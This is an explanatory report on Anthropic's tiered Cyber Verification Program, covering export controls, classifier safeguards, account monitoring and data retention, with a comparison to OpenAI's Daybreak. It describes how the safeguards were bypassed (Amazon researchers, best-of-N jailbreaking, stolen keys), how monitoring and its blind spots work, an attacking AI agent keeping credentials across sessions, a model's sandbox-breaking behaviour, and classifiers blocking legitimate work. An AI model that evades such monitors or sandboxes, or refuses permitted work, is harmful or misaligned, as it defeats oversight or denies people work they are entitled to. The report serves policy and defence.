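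Finally, requirements rise with each tier, so an applicant that qualifies for one can fail at the next. For Specialized Access, someone besides Anthropic also takes part in the decision.

### The US government's part

As far as Anthropic has said, the US government takes part in reviews only for Specialized Access, not for the two lower tiers.

On its help page, Anthropic does not name the agencies involved or say who decides if it and the government disagree. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the agencies Anthropic had worked with that spring on a presidential order about advanced AI: the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, the Department of Commerce and several national security agencies. Any of these might have a view on whom Anthropic should admit.

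The joint review continues the collaboration through which Anthropic was expanding Glasswing in August. Glasswing members who moved into Specialized Access did not need new approval for "current models", so later models may require another review. Anthropic says it is still working with the government to make more organizations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

It makes sense to involve a government because it may have intelligence about an applicant that no certificate would reveal, and the wrong choice could put a city's electricity at risk. But applicants can't see or correct that intelligence, and companies outside the United States have to accept that American officials will help decide.

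### The June export controls

In June, American officials had already ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive reached the company at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June and took effect immediately. According to Anthropic, the letter contained no details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

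The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

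If those tests are right, cutting off Fable 5 kept very little from attackers. The case for cutting off Mythos 5 on this evidence was even weaker, because its vetted users had no need to get around cyber safeguards that were already lifted for them. But Anthropic was a party to the dispute, and the government may have had concerns it didn't mention in the letter.

The order applied to foreigners inside the United States because American export law can treat giving a foreign national controlled technology there as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". Even a company in Ohio with one Canadian engineer was therefore affected. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls based on users' nationality.

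On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them "certain trusted partners" in a letter that Fortune (2026) quotes from Bloomberg's reporting. In a second letter, dated 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export or re-export Fable 5 or Mythos 5, or to make them available to foreign nationals in the United States, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

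Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was slower to restore Mythos 5. On the day the controls ended, it was still working out with the government which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could regain access. It announced on 1 July that access to both models was restored, but did not say whether this included every foreign partner. It also promised the government earlier pre-release access to powerful models and their safeguards, and quick notice of serious ways around those safeguards.

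*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also pressured OpenAI, asking it to limit the rollout of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

### Applicants outside the United States

Now that the controls are gone, a hospital in Lyon can apply for Defense Access with the same documents as one in Ohio. Anthropic publishes no nationality requirement for any tier, though it takes an applicant's country into account when it considers the legal environment. Foreign organizations have had access to Mythos before. Those that joined Glasswing in June came from Australia, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, among other countries, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*, which cites the *Financial Times*.

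Specialized Access is harder to plan for. A Japanese grid operator's red team, for example, can get the least restricted tools for testing Japanese equipment only after a favourable review from Anthropic and the US government, and that review has no target date.

Foreign members of any tier could also lose access if the US government again barred foreign nationals, as it did without notice in June. The new application process would not make a second order much easier to handle. Anthropic checks the identity of the person who files an organization's application, but it does not list identity documents as a requirement for colleagues who later receive access. Anthropic might therefore again be unable to tell which users were foreign nationals, and American members could lose access too.

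## How do the safeguards on the models change with the tier?

Approval changes the filters around the model, not the model itself. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training), according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. Anthropic also uses the filters to separate the three tiers.

### How the classifiers check a request

Anthropic checks requests to Fable 5.1 in two stages. First, a small detector called a probe screens all traffic for anything related to cybersecurity by reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Most conversations get no further check. When the probe flags an exchange, a separate language model trained as a classifier examines it, and Anthropic combines the two results to decide whether to block. Running a language model on every conversation would be expensive, which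 is presumably why the probe goes first.

To train the classifier, Anthropic collected cyber exchanges that broke its rules. It then added variants resembling the evasion attempts it feared most, including some its own automated attackers had produced. It gave extra weight to long tasks, in which the model carries out many steps by itself, because it thinks they are what makes widespread abuse possible.

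The response to a flagged request depends on the model. Anthropic's help page says only that the earlier Opus and Sonnet models block it. On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 passes it to Opus 4.8, as Fable 5 did. A programmer who sets off the filter by accident therefore still gets an answer, though from a weaker model. Someone who wants an exploit gains little, because Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards. The classifiers fired consistently on all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so the company treats Fable 5.1's cyber skill as practically the same as Opus 4.8's and reports no separate scores.

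Anthropic also hired outside companies to attack these safeguards. Two of them, Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs, together sent more than 13,000 prompts and requests. Trajectory Labs found no universal way past the filters and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. 10a Labs got nothing an attacker could have used as a weapon. Anthropic still doesn't expect the classifiers to be perfectly robust.

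### When the model itself refuses

Claude may decline a request that passes the classifiers, because Anthropic trains its models to turn down harmful requests. According to the current help page, members may encounter both classifier blocks and refusals by the model, even on work that their tier allows. Loosening the classifiers does not retrain the model, so its tendency to refuse presumably remains in every tier.

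For most people, the model itself rarely refuses requests. Anthropic tested its models on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, with the production filters switched off. Fable 5.1 refused none of them through the API and 0.34% in the Claude app. Sonnet 5, an older and smaller model, refused 0.59% through the API and 1.54% in the app. The prompts covered 16 policy areas, so these numbers are only a rough guide to cyber work, but they suggest that when an analyst's harmless request fails on Fable 5.1, a classifier is a more likely cause than the model itself.

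Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent, again without the production filters. Opus 5.5 assisted with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. That is a reasonable trade-off in the public version, where the classifiers are there to catch malicious requests the model accepts. In the higher tiers, where Anthropic has loosened the classifiers, the lower refusal rate leaves less protection if a member is dishonest.

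A related weakness is that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization it cannot verify. This helps testers who have a signed contract, but a model has no good way to check a contract, so who may attack which system has to be decided outside the conversation.

### From two categories to three tiers

The first CVP lifted the blocks on "high risk dual use" work for every member. The three tiers divide that category into parts, and each tier lifts the blocks on one more part.

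Anthropic still blocks "prohibited use" at every level. Todd reports that Red Team Access, for instance, has real-time blocks on deploying ransomware and damaging physical systems.

Anthropic has also changed what it allows people to do without applying. On Fable 5, it tried to block searches for very complex vulnerabilities. With Opus 5 in July, and then with Fable 5.1, it began letting everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write. It still blocks the same search on the public models in compiled binaries, the machine instructions that a computer runs.

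The reasoning is that a program's owner has the source code, while an attacker often has only the binary. This is a decent rule of thumb, but attackers can also download the source code of Linux or FFmpeg, and a hospital checking the software in an infusion pump it bought will usually have only the binary. Anthropic acknowledges that people sometimes have innocent reasons to search binaries, but it blocks these searches because it considers the technique more commonly offensive.

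### What the models can do without the filters

In Anthropic's tests with all safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 was far better than its predecessors at exploiting flaws but no better at finding them.

| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147: working exploits in 250 trials | 131 | 221 | 245 |
| OSS-Fuzz: number of times the model took control of what the program runs | 4 | 13 | 17 |
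| OSS-Fuzz: share of trials in which the model at least found a flaw | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |

In the Firefox test, the model receives 50 groups of known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine and has to turn one into an exploit that copies a secret file. The test leaves out the sandbox that normally isolates a web page from the rest of the computer, so a successful exploit would not be enough to take over someone's machine through a website. The model succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, so the test can no longer measure much improvement.

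OSS-Fuzz, which Anthropic built on a Google project of the same name, is a harder test. The model gets a fully patched open-source program and no hint about where a flaw might be. The test uses about 830 starting points in 228 projects. Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in nearly four in five trials, but it reached the top grade on only 17 targets, or about 2%.

ExploitBench, an outside benchmark, covers 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives a vulnerable version and its patch, with the engine's usual defences switched on. Mythos 5.1 built a full exploit in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. This is a concern for defenders because criminals can also read a published patch and attack machines that have not installed it yet. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 real vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.1 again did better than Mythos 5, though each model judged whether its own exploits had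 used the intended flaw.

Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two levels of cyber risk. Models at this level still need people to carry out a large operation, and Anthropic has not seen Mythos 5.1 invent new kinds of attack. It adds that the model is getting closer to the upper level.

Three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which matches or beats Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in its system card. Anyone can buy Opus 5.5, so classifiers are now the main barrier between the public and the strongest cyber skills, rather than limits on who can use the model. Anthropic applied the same policy as on Opus 5, and its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model comes with the safeguards developed for Anthropic's most capable models.

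Sonnet 5.5 followed within a week. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was the first Sonnet with the cyber limits Anthropic had reserved for its best models. In June Anthropic had judged its predecessor, Sonnet 5, much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5 and given it lighter safeguards, like those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In a later comparison, the filters on Sonnet 5 missed some of the binary searches they should have caught. The stricter limits on Sonnet 5.5 probably mean that Anthropic no longer regards its mid-range models as too weak to worry about. They also mean that a security team cannot avoid the blocks by switching to the cheaper model, as it might have done in the summer.

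### What CyScenarioBench asks of a model

To show that the tiers differ, Anthropic ran a test on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark for long attacks. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, explains how it built the benchmark in a working draft, *CyScenarioBench*.

Irregular studies real incidents to work out what the attackers decided at each point and what limited them. It turns this into an attack tree, which maps the possible routes to a goal and records what an attacker needs before each step. It then builds a new simulated organization in which a model can try those routes. The three levels of difficulty are a task, which tests one skill; a path, which follows one branch of the tree through several steps; and a campaign, which is a full attack with several possible routes.

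The simulated organizations have login pages, internal wikis, old misconfigured systems and employees played by software, some more suspicious than others. In some scenarios, the model has to find a password in a recorded meeting, then work out which machines the password opens and whether using it would set off an alarm. The networks include monitoring tools that react to an intruder, which AISI's simulated networks in April lacked.

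A model can therefore be good at every separate step and still fail. Irregular records whether it failed by losing track of what it had done, choosing the wrong branch, pursuing a dead end, or acting on a network state that didn't exist. Irregular's draft does not give an exact rule for passing a scenario. Anthropic's figures count the trials that the model completed.

Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models cannot see the answers in training, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating Anthropic's test. Irregular concedes that simulations cannot fully reproduce a working company, that its measurements of slowly accumulating errors are coarse, and that the benchmark does not yet properly cover several models working together.

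### Anthropic's test of the tiers

Todd reports the following results. The percentages in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of underlying rates that fit each result reasonably well.

| Setting | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| No membership | All, at the first prompt | None |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50, or 92% (81–97%) | At most 4 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 (0–7%) | 34 of 50, or 68% (54–79%) |
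| No safeguards | None | The same rate as with Red Team Access |

Todd does not name the model, but it was probably Opus 5.5. He calls it "the generally available model", which rules out Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was describing Opus 5.5 that month as its most capable cyber model. The success rate is not enough to identify the model, because Mythos 5.1 scores 61.7% on the same benchmark, well inside the interval around 68%.

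With only 50 trials per tier, the percentages are imprecise. They may be less precise than the intervals suggest, because the intervals assume independent trials. If Anthropic ran a handful of scenarios several times each, trials of the same scenario would tend to succeed or fail together. Even so, the difference between Defense Access and Red Team Access, 46 blocks against zero, is too large to be due to chance.

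The important result is that the classifiers stepped in zero times under Red Team Access. The equal success rates under Red Team Access and without safeguards add little to this, because without interventions the model does what it would have done anyway.

Red Team Access therefore has no working filter for this kind of attack, so Anthropic relies on having picked trustworthy members and on noticing if one misbehaves. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the whole program as a bargain in which specialists accept closer surveillance in exchange for Claude without its filters. On this test, that description fits Red Team Access well but Defense Access poorly, since Defense Access members would still have been blocked in about nine attacks out of ten.

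The lack of blocks was also deliberate. A penetration tester's job is to carry out multi-stage attacks, and a filter that stopped a quarter of those attacks would make the tier useless to testers.

Anthropic says it still stops ransomware and physical damage under Red Team Access, but no trial in the test triggered a block, so the results don't show whether those blocks work. The results also can't show what Specialized Access adds, because Red Team Access already blocked no trials, and the extra permissions in Specialized Access concern equipment such as power grids, which would need a separate test.

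It is also unclear how far the Defense Access trials got before the classifiers stopped them. In the trials without membership, the classifiers blocked the first prompt. A block at the twentieth step of a campaign would count the same in the total as one at the first prompt, even though the model might already have moved through half the network. The four trials with no block may not all have succeeded. If the model completed them at its usual rate, about three would have succeeded.

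Few attempts get through, but Defense Access is also the easiest tier to enter. Anyone who used it for attacks would on average be blocked more than eleven times for every attempt that got through, and whoever monitors the accounts should easily notice that pattern.

### Legitimate work that the filters still block

A filter that blocked every message would have stopped attacks even better than Defense Access did. The CyScenarioBench results include no defensive work, so they cannot show how often the safeguards block honest analysts.

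Some mistakes are inevitable, because harmless requests far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose that one in a thousand cyber requests is malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 99 malicious ones and 999 harmless ones. The real proportions are unknown, but Anthropic admitted in June that making safeguards both strong and precise was a major challenge.

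Anthropic has knowingly accepted more of these mistakes in its newest models. It gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model was more capable. It did the same for Opus 5.5, which it calls a temporary measure while it works on the false positives. In October it named secure coding as an area where it was still trying to reduce them. So an ordinary developer may have been interrupted more often on a newer model than on an older one, even though the written rules had become more permissive.

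To measure how often its classifiers block defensive work, Anthropic sampled security-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. The sample may understate the problem, since people whose work the older models kept blocking had probably stopped asking.

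The most recent figures are better, with Fable 5.2 blocking 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). The article also reports Anthropic's claim that the safeguards are as strong as before. A filter can block fewer requests by missing more attacks, but if Anthropic is right, more than half of the requests that the previous filter blocked in those tests should have been allowed.

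In June yurukusa (2026), who maintains add-ons for Claude Code and had used the tool for more than 800 hours, listed legitimate jobs that could set off the filter, including installing software on one's own circuit boards, checking one's own systems for weaknesses and making one's own programs harder to attack. A block may also force the user to restart a session and pay again for the same work. One user's page isn't enough to establish how common these blocks are, and this one predates the changes to the classifiers in July and September.

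In May, AppSec Santa (2026) described another researcher's easier experience, in which Claude blocked the researcher in the morning and the first CVP approved them the same afternoon, so the work could continue. Approval would now take longer if the work involved writing exploits, because Red Team Access takes at least two weeks. Defense Access is granted faster but would leave most of the blocks on that work in place.

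The safeguards can still wrongly block members' work after they are approved. Anthropic says it is still reducing false positives for approved work "across tiers", which includes the two tiers whose members have already proved that their job involves attacking systems. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a block does not by itself mean that the user has broken a rule.

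## How are approved accounts secured and monitored?

The classifiers blocked no attacks in Anthropic's test of Red Team Access, so a thief who broke into a member's account could use Claude to attack others without ever submitting a passport or a client reference. A dishonest employee of a member could also use the account for attacks, without having to break in.

Some recent attempts to misuse Claude involved credentials (account passwords and keys) stolen from business customers, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. This kind of theft is hard to spot because, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, each request a thief sends with a stolen key looks ordinary by itself.

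### Security controls for each tier

An organization has to attest that it has the controls for its tier. In early December Anthropic listed these:

| Control | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Any kind; phishing-resistant from 15 December | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant |
| API keys | Replaced at least every seven days; none from 15 December | Replaced at least every seven days; off in the Console | Replaced at least every seven days; off in the Console |
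| Accounts on the company's own email domain | Not required | Required | Required |
| Devices | No rule | Controlled by the organization | Centrally managed, with malware protection |
| Outbound network controls | Not required | Required | Required |
| Background checks on staff | Not required | Required | Required |
| Single sign-on (one company login for all services) | Not required | Not required | Required |

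Multi-factor authentication requires more than a password to open an account. The common version adds a six-digit code from a phone. If an employee types the password and code into a criminal's copy of the login page, the criminal can enter both on the real page a few seconds later. Phishing-resistant methods, such as passkeys and hardware security keys, prevent this. The device signs a message tied to the address of the site the user is actually on, so the real site rejects a signature collected by a fake one.

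Programs can't tap a security key, so developers usually give them an API key, a long string of characters sent with every request. Anyone who has the string can use it, usually from any computer and without a second factor, and such strings tend to end up in source code, chat messages and old backups. Anthropic lets ordinary customers choose how long a key lasts, from three hours to "Never", so a contractor who left two years ago could still have a working key. The seven-day rule gives a thief a week at most, but that is still plenty of time to misuse a model that can write an exploit overnight.

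Anthropic wants members to replace API keys with Workload Identity Federation, which leaves no permanent secret to copy. A member's program first gets a signed token from an identity system the member already uses, such as Okta or Google Cloud. Anthropic checks that token against rules the member has set and returns a second token that expires within minutes, according to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*. Each program can also have its own service account, so the audit logs record which program made a request, according to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026).

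An intruder who controls the machine can still request new tokens for as long as they stay on it. The device and network rules in the upper tiers help protect against such an intruder. Outbound network controls limit the outside addresses a machine can contact, making it harder for an intruder, or an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions, to send data out or attack someone else's server.

From 15 December, Defense Access members can no longer use ordinary phone codes or API keys. The regional hospital with four analysts will need only four passkeys if they use Claude just in a browser. If they have written scripts that send suspicious emails to Claude, the change is more work because every script needs the new kind of login. In the Console, loosened safeguards apply only to workspaces that meet the program's requirements, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude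 Console*. A team that misses the deadline will therefore probably be blocked again.

Anthropic can check in the Console whether a workspace allows API keys, but it relies on testing firms to attest that they ran background checks.

### How monitoring works

Login rules do nothing about a member who means harm, so Anthropic also checks what members do with the models.

Monitoring starts with storing approved accounts' prompts and Claude's answers. For the Mythos and Fable models, Anthropic stores every customer's data for at least 30 days by default, according to its *Covered Models*. *Covered Models* does not list Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5, so a company with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement can normally use them without any storage. A company that joins the CVP must accept storage for its work under the program on those models too, unless it has an exemption.

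Automated systems then search the stored conversations for signs of harm. They need the history because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. A filter that checked each request separately would treat these as unrelated attempts. Anthropic's September threat report described a larger case, an operation against roughly 50 organizations. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an AI agent in that operation handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

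When the systems flag a conversation, a person may read it. By default, no Anthropic employee can open stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled route, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

If the reviewers find misuse, Anthropic can narrow the member's access or end it. The company automatically deletes unflagged data after 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep the data longer.

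Anthropic has not said how many CVP members it has flagged or removed, what triggers a flag, or how soon a reviewer looks at one. The triggers matter most for Red Team Access, where authorized and criminal attacks can look alike. A reviewer could presumably check whether the target belongs to the member, or whether the account is suddenly active from a new country. In many cases, the reviewer would have to ask the member for the contract authorizing the attack. By then the attack might be over, since this kind of monitoring reviews conversations after they happen.

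### Why banks and hospitals objected

Many regulated companies had chosen Claude because their agreements let them use it with nothing stored. The June rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 overrode those agreements, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* noted at the time.

When a bank lets a new company hold its data, it has to notify customers, rewrite contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Human review was a separate problem, because regulated firms often have strict rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public financial information or reports on drug safety. They already have staff trained and cleared to read this material. The firms accepted that someone should review suspicious conversations, but they wanted their own staff to do it.

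American hospitals need a contract called a business associate agreement with any company that handles patient records for them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quotes a user whose organization had such an agreement with Amazon but not with Anthropic, so it could not legally share health data under the new rule. A German user called the change a "deal breaker". These comments are anonymous, but Anthropic conceded that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the models difficult to use with retention on.

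Security teams have an extra reason to worry because their conversations with Claude can contain source code, network layouts and lists of unfixed flaws. An intruder who reached Anthropic's stored data could find such lists from many members in one place.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which continues the monitoring but lets customers store their prompts and answers in their own accounts with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. Alerts go to the customer's security staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to read the conversations. Customers can adopt customer-owned storage, their own keys and fully automated review separately.

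Anthropic worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. The chief information security officer of Wells Fargo said the bank got "exactly what we asked for". Help Net Security cautions that these were large buyers who had chosen to take part, so their approval is little evidence of what smaller companies need. It also notes that Anthropic has not disclosed how long the rolling window is, or why the standard retention period is 30 days. An attacker who knew the length of the window could spread an operation over a longer period.

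Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider to store, read, write and transfer the data, and has to staff the alert queue. A large bank already has people watching such queues around the clock, while the hospital's four analysts would have to add this one to what they already watch.

In September, Anthropic planned to make EFS broadly available "later this fall". Until then, eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero retention. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS entered public beta in late November. The alerts, now called "Safety Cases", contain neither prompts nor answers, so an analyst who receives one has to look up the conversation in the company's own storage. According to Pogorelec, the beta covered Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google, with Microsoft Foundry to follow.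 In early December, Anthropic still wrote on the CVP help page that members could use EFS once it became generally available.

Sending alerts to the customer works well when someone has stolen a key, because the customer also wants to catch the thief. But if the customer is misusing the model, the alert goes to the suspect. It is unclear whether Anthropic also learns of the alerts. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI previewed a rival system that does send the AI company a signal, without the text that triggered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

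### The restriction on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock sells access to models from many AI companies, and its customers' data used to stay inside Amazon Web Services (AWS), where those companies never saw it. In June, customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to agree to share their data with Anthropic. AWS has since dropped that requirement. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now keeps the data for up to 30 days, has its own staff do the human review that Anthropic requires for Fable, and shares none of the content with Anthropic.

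That arrangement isn't enough for the CVP. Anthropic says Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the program requires by default. Since AWS staff already review Fable traffic, Anthropic probably means review by its own staff. The rules for Google's Agent Platform support this reading, because CVP members there must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use.

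A Bedrock customer that lets AWS store its conversations can't join the CVP, but one with an exemption from storage can, even though nobody reviews its conversations afterward. Anthropic presumably accepts this lack of review because it decides who gets an exemption. The real-time classifiers for the member's tier still apply.

A bank's security team that uses Claude only through Bedrock can apply for Defense Access now and use it with zero retention if the bank has an exemption for the Fable models. However, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* gives 31 December as the last day of zero retention for customers eligible for EFS. After that, AWS will store their Fable traffic for up to 30 days. AWS plans to let EFS customers use their own storage and keys.

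If the bank has no exemption, it can ask its account team for one or wait for EFS. It could also apply through Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service where Anthropic handles the stored data, but it would then have to do the vendor paperwork it probably chose Bedrock to avoid.

### The privacy dispute

Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, made the fullest case against retention in June. He argued that Anthropic could now access its customers' inputs and outputs, including through human review, wherever the data was stored. Because Anthropic is American, the US CLOUD Act could also let the authorities demand that data, and Farris doubted that the company would resist government pressure. He also blamed Amazon for not warning security teams, since a single command could turn on data sharing for a whole account before they had heard of it.

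Anthropic replies that it stores the data to detect misuse, and that it has never trained models on business customers' data without explicit permission and never will. That addresses the fear that a bank's prompts might turn up in a future Claude model. Farris's point about who can read or demand the data still stands, because a court order would cover stored conversations regardless of why Anthropic stored them.

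EFS is a better but incomplete answer to that objection. Anthropic cannot hand over data it does not hold, but a European company that stores its logs with Amazon, Microsoft or Google is still storing them with an American company. Using its own encryption keys should make the logs harder to hand over. The monitoring software also has to read the conversations, so customers have to trust that only the software reads them.

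Penetration-testing firms benefit least from zero retention because, under the CVP, it covers only internal use. A firm with an exemption still has to accept storage of the prompts it sends when working for clients. Those prompts may describe exactly how to break into a client's network, and the client may want a say in where they are stored.

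## How does the program compare with OpenAI's trusted access for cybersecurity?

A penetration-testing firm that dislikes Anthropic's terms can apply to OpenAI's program for vetted security specialists, which launched two months before Project Glasswing. OpenAI has since renamed and rebuilt the program. By December 2026 it closely resembled the CVP, though the rules differ in ways that matter to particular applicants.

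### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. People who proved their identity could use its models for security work with fewer interruptions. OpenAI still prohibited stealing data, making or spreading malware, and destructive or unauthorized testing. It also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

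In mid-April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to accept more security requests, to its trusted access program. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026). Companies applied through their OpenAI account representative. Individuals submitted a photo of an identity document, which the company Persona processed. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, Willison (2026) found the announcement "difficult to follow", and the program has not become simpler since.

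OpenAI released its next cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a limited preview on 7 May, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). CyberMaterial reports that in June OpenAI gave an improved version to only about 30 partners at first.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still testing. Critical is the top level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities. Three days later it split its access program, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. For defensive work, Daybreak Blue loosened the safeguards on general models. Daybreak Red gave access to the specially trained cyber models, including a new one, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

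GPT-6 Astra went on general release in September, and OpenAI (2026) rated it Critical, the first time it had given a model that rating. Ordinary users could have Astra review and patch code but not write a proof-of-concept exploit, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, built from Astra. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers could use GPT-6 Cyber at first.

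### Joining Daybreak and what each level unlocks

A company applies to OpenAI's program through its API account or through ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Any employee can start the form, but an administrator has to submit it. One approval covers both kinds of account, whereas Anthropic requires a separate application for each. Individuals and governments have their own forms, and individuals must be at least 18.

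OpenAI may ask applicants about their security skills, the work they want to do and the account they will use. It then considers identity, risk, intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A company's answers on the form become part of its contract with OpenAI.

After approval, an administrator has to switch Daybreak on for particular users or projects. The user then has to turn it on for each request, with a toggle in Codex or a setting in the API call. A request made without both steps gets the ordinary refusals.

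What a member gets also depends on the model. These were the rules in late November:

| Model | Not approved | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red | Fewer refusals |
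| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Blue members therefore face the same safeguards as everyone else on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. The regional hospital's four analysts could reverse-engineer malware with fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but not on Astra. Anthropic's Defense Access would loosen the safeguards for them on Mythos 5.2.

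OpenAI may be slowly relaxing this restriction. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* that the company was giving more organizations and individual researchers early access to Astra through Blue. But under the rules later that month, most Blue members still had standard safeguards on Astra, so the early access probably covers a selected group.

### The two programs side by side

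The comparison below uses OpenAI's rules from late November and Anthropic's from early December. "Not stated" means the company gives no answer on its program's help page.

| | Anthropic's CVP | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 in every tier | General models up to GPT-6.2, depending on level; cyber models in Red |
| Levels | Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access | Blue and Red, plus separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
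| Individuals | Defense Access only | Blue only, with a few exceptions |
| Proof required | Identity or business verification; a published list of evidence for Red Team Access | Identity and "trust information"; accepted evidence not stated |
| Remaining blocks | Prohibited uses in every tier; most attack work in Defense Access | Some safeguards even in Red; details for each level not stated |
| Data retention | Required unless the organization has an exemption | Approval does not include zero retention, which customers arrange separately |
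| Use for customers | Separate approval for each service or product | Prohibited; a separate partner program covers products for customers |
| US government's part in admission | Joint review for Specialized Access | Not stated |
| Number of members | Not stated; Glasswing had about 200 organizations in June | Not stated; in April OpenAI planned for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams |

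Anthropic publishes more than OpenAI does about what it wants from applicants. The three-person testing firm can find out before applying to the CVP that two of its testers need certificates, but it would have to guess which evidence OpenAI will accept. Anthropic also publishes target review times, though it misses one of them, while OpenAI's help page lists none.

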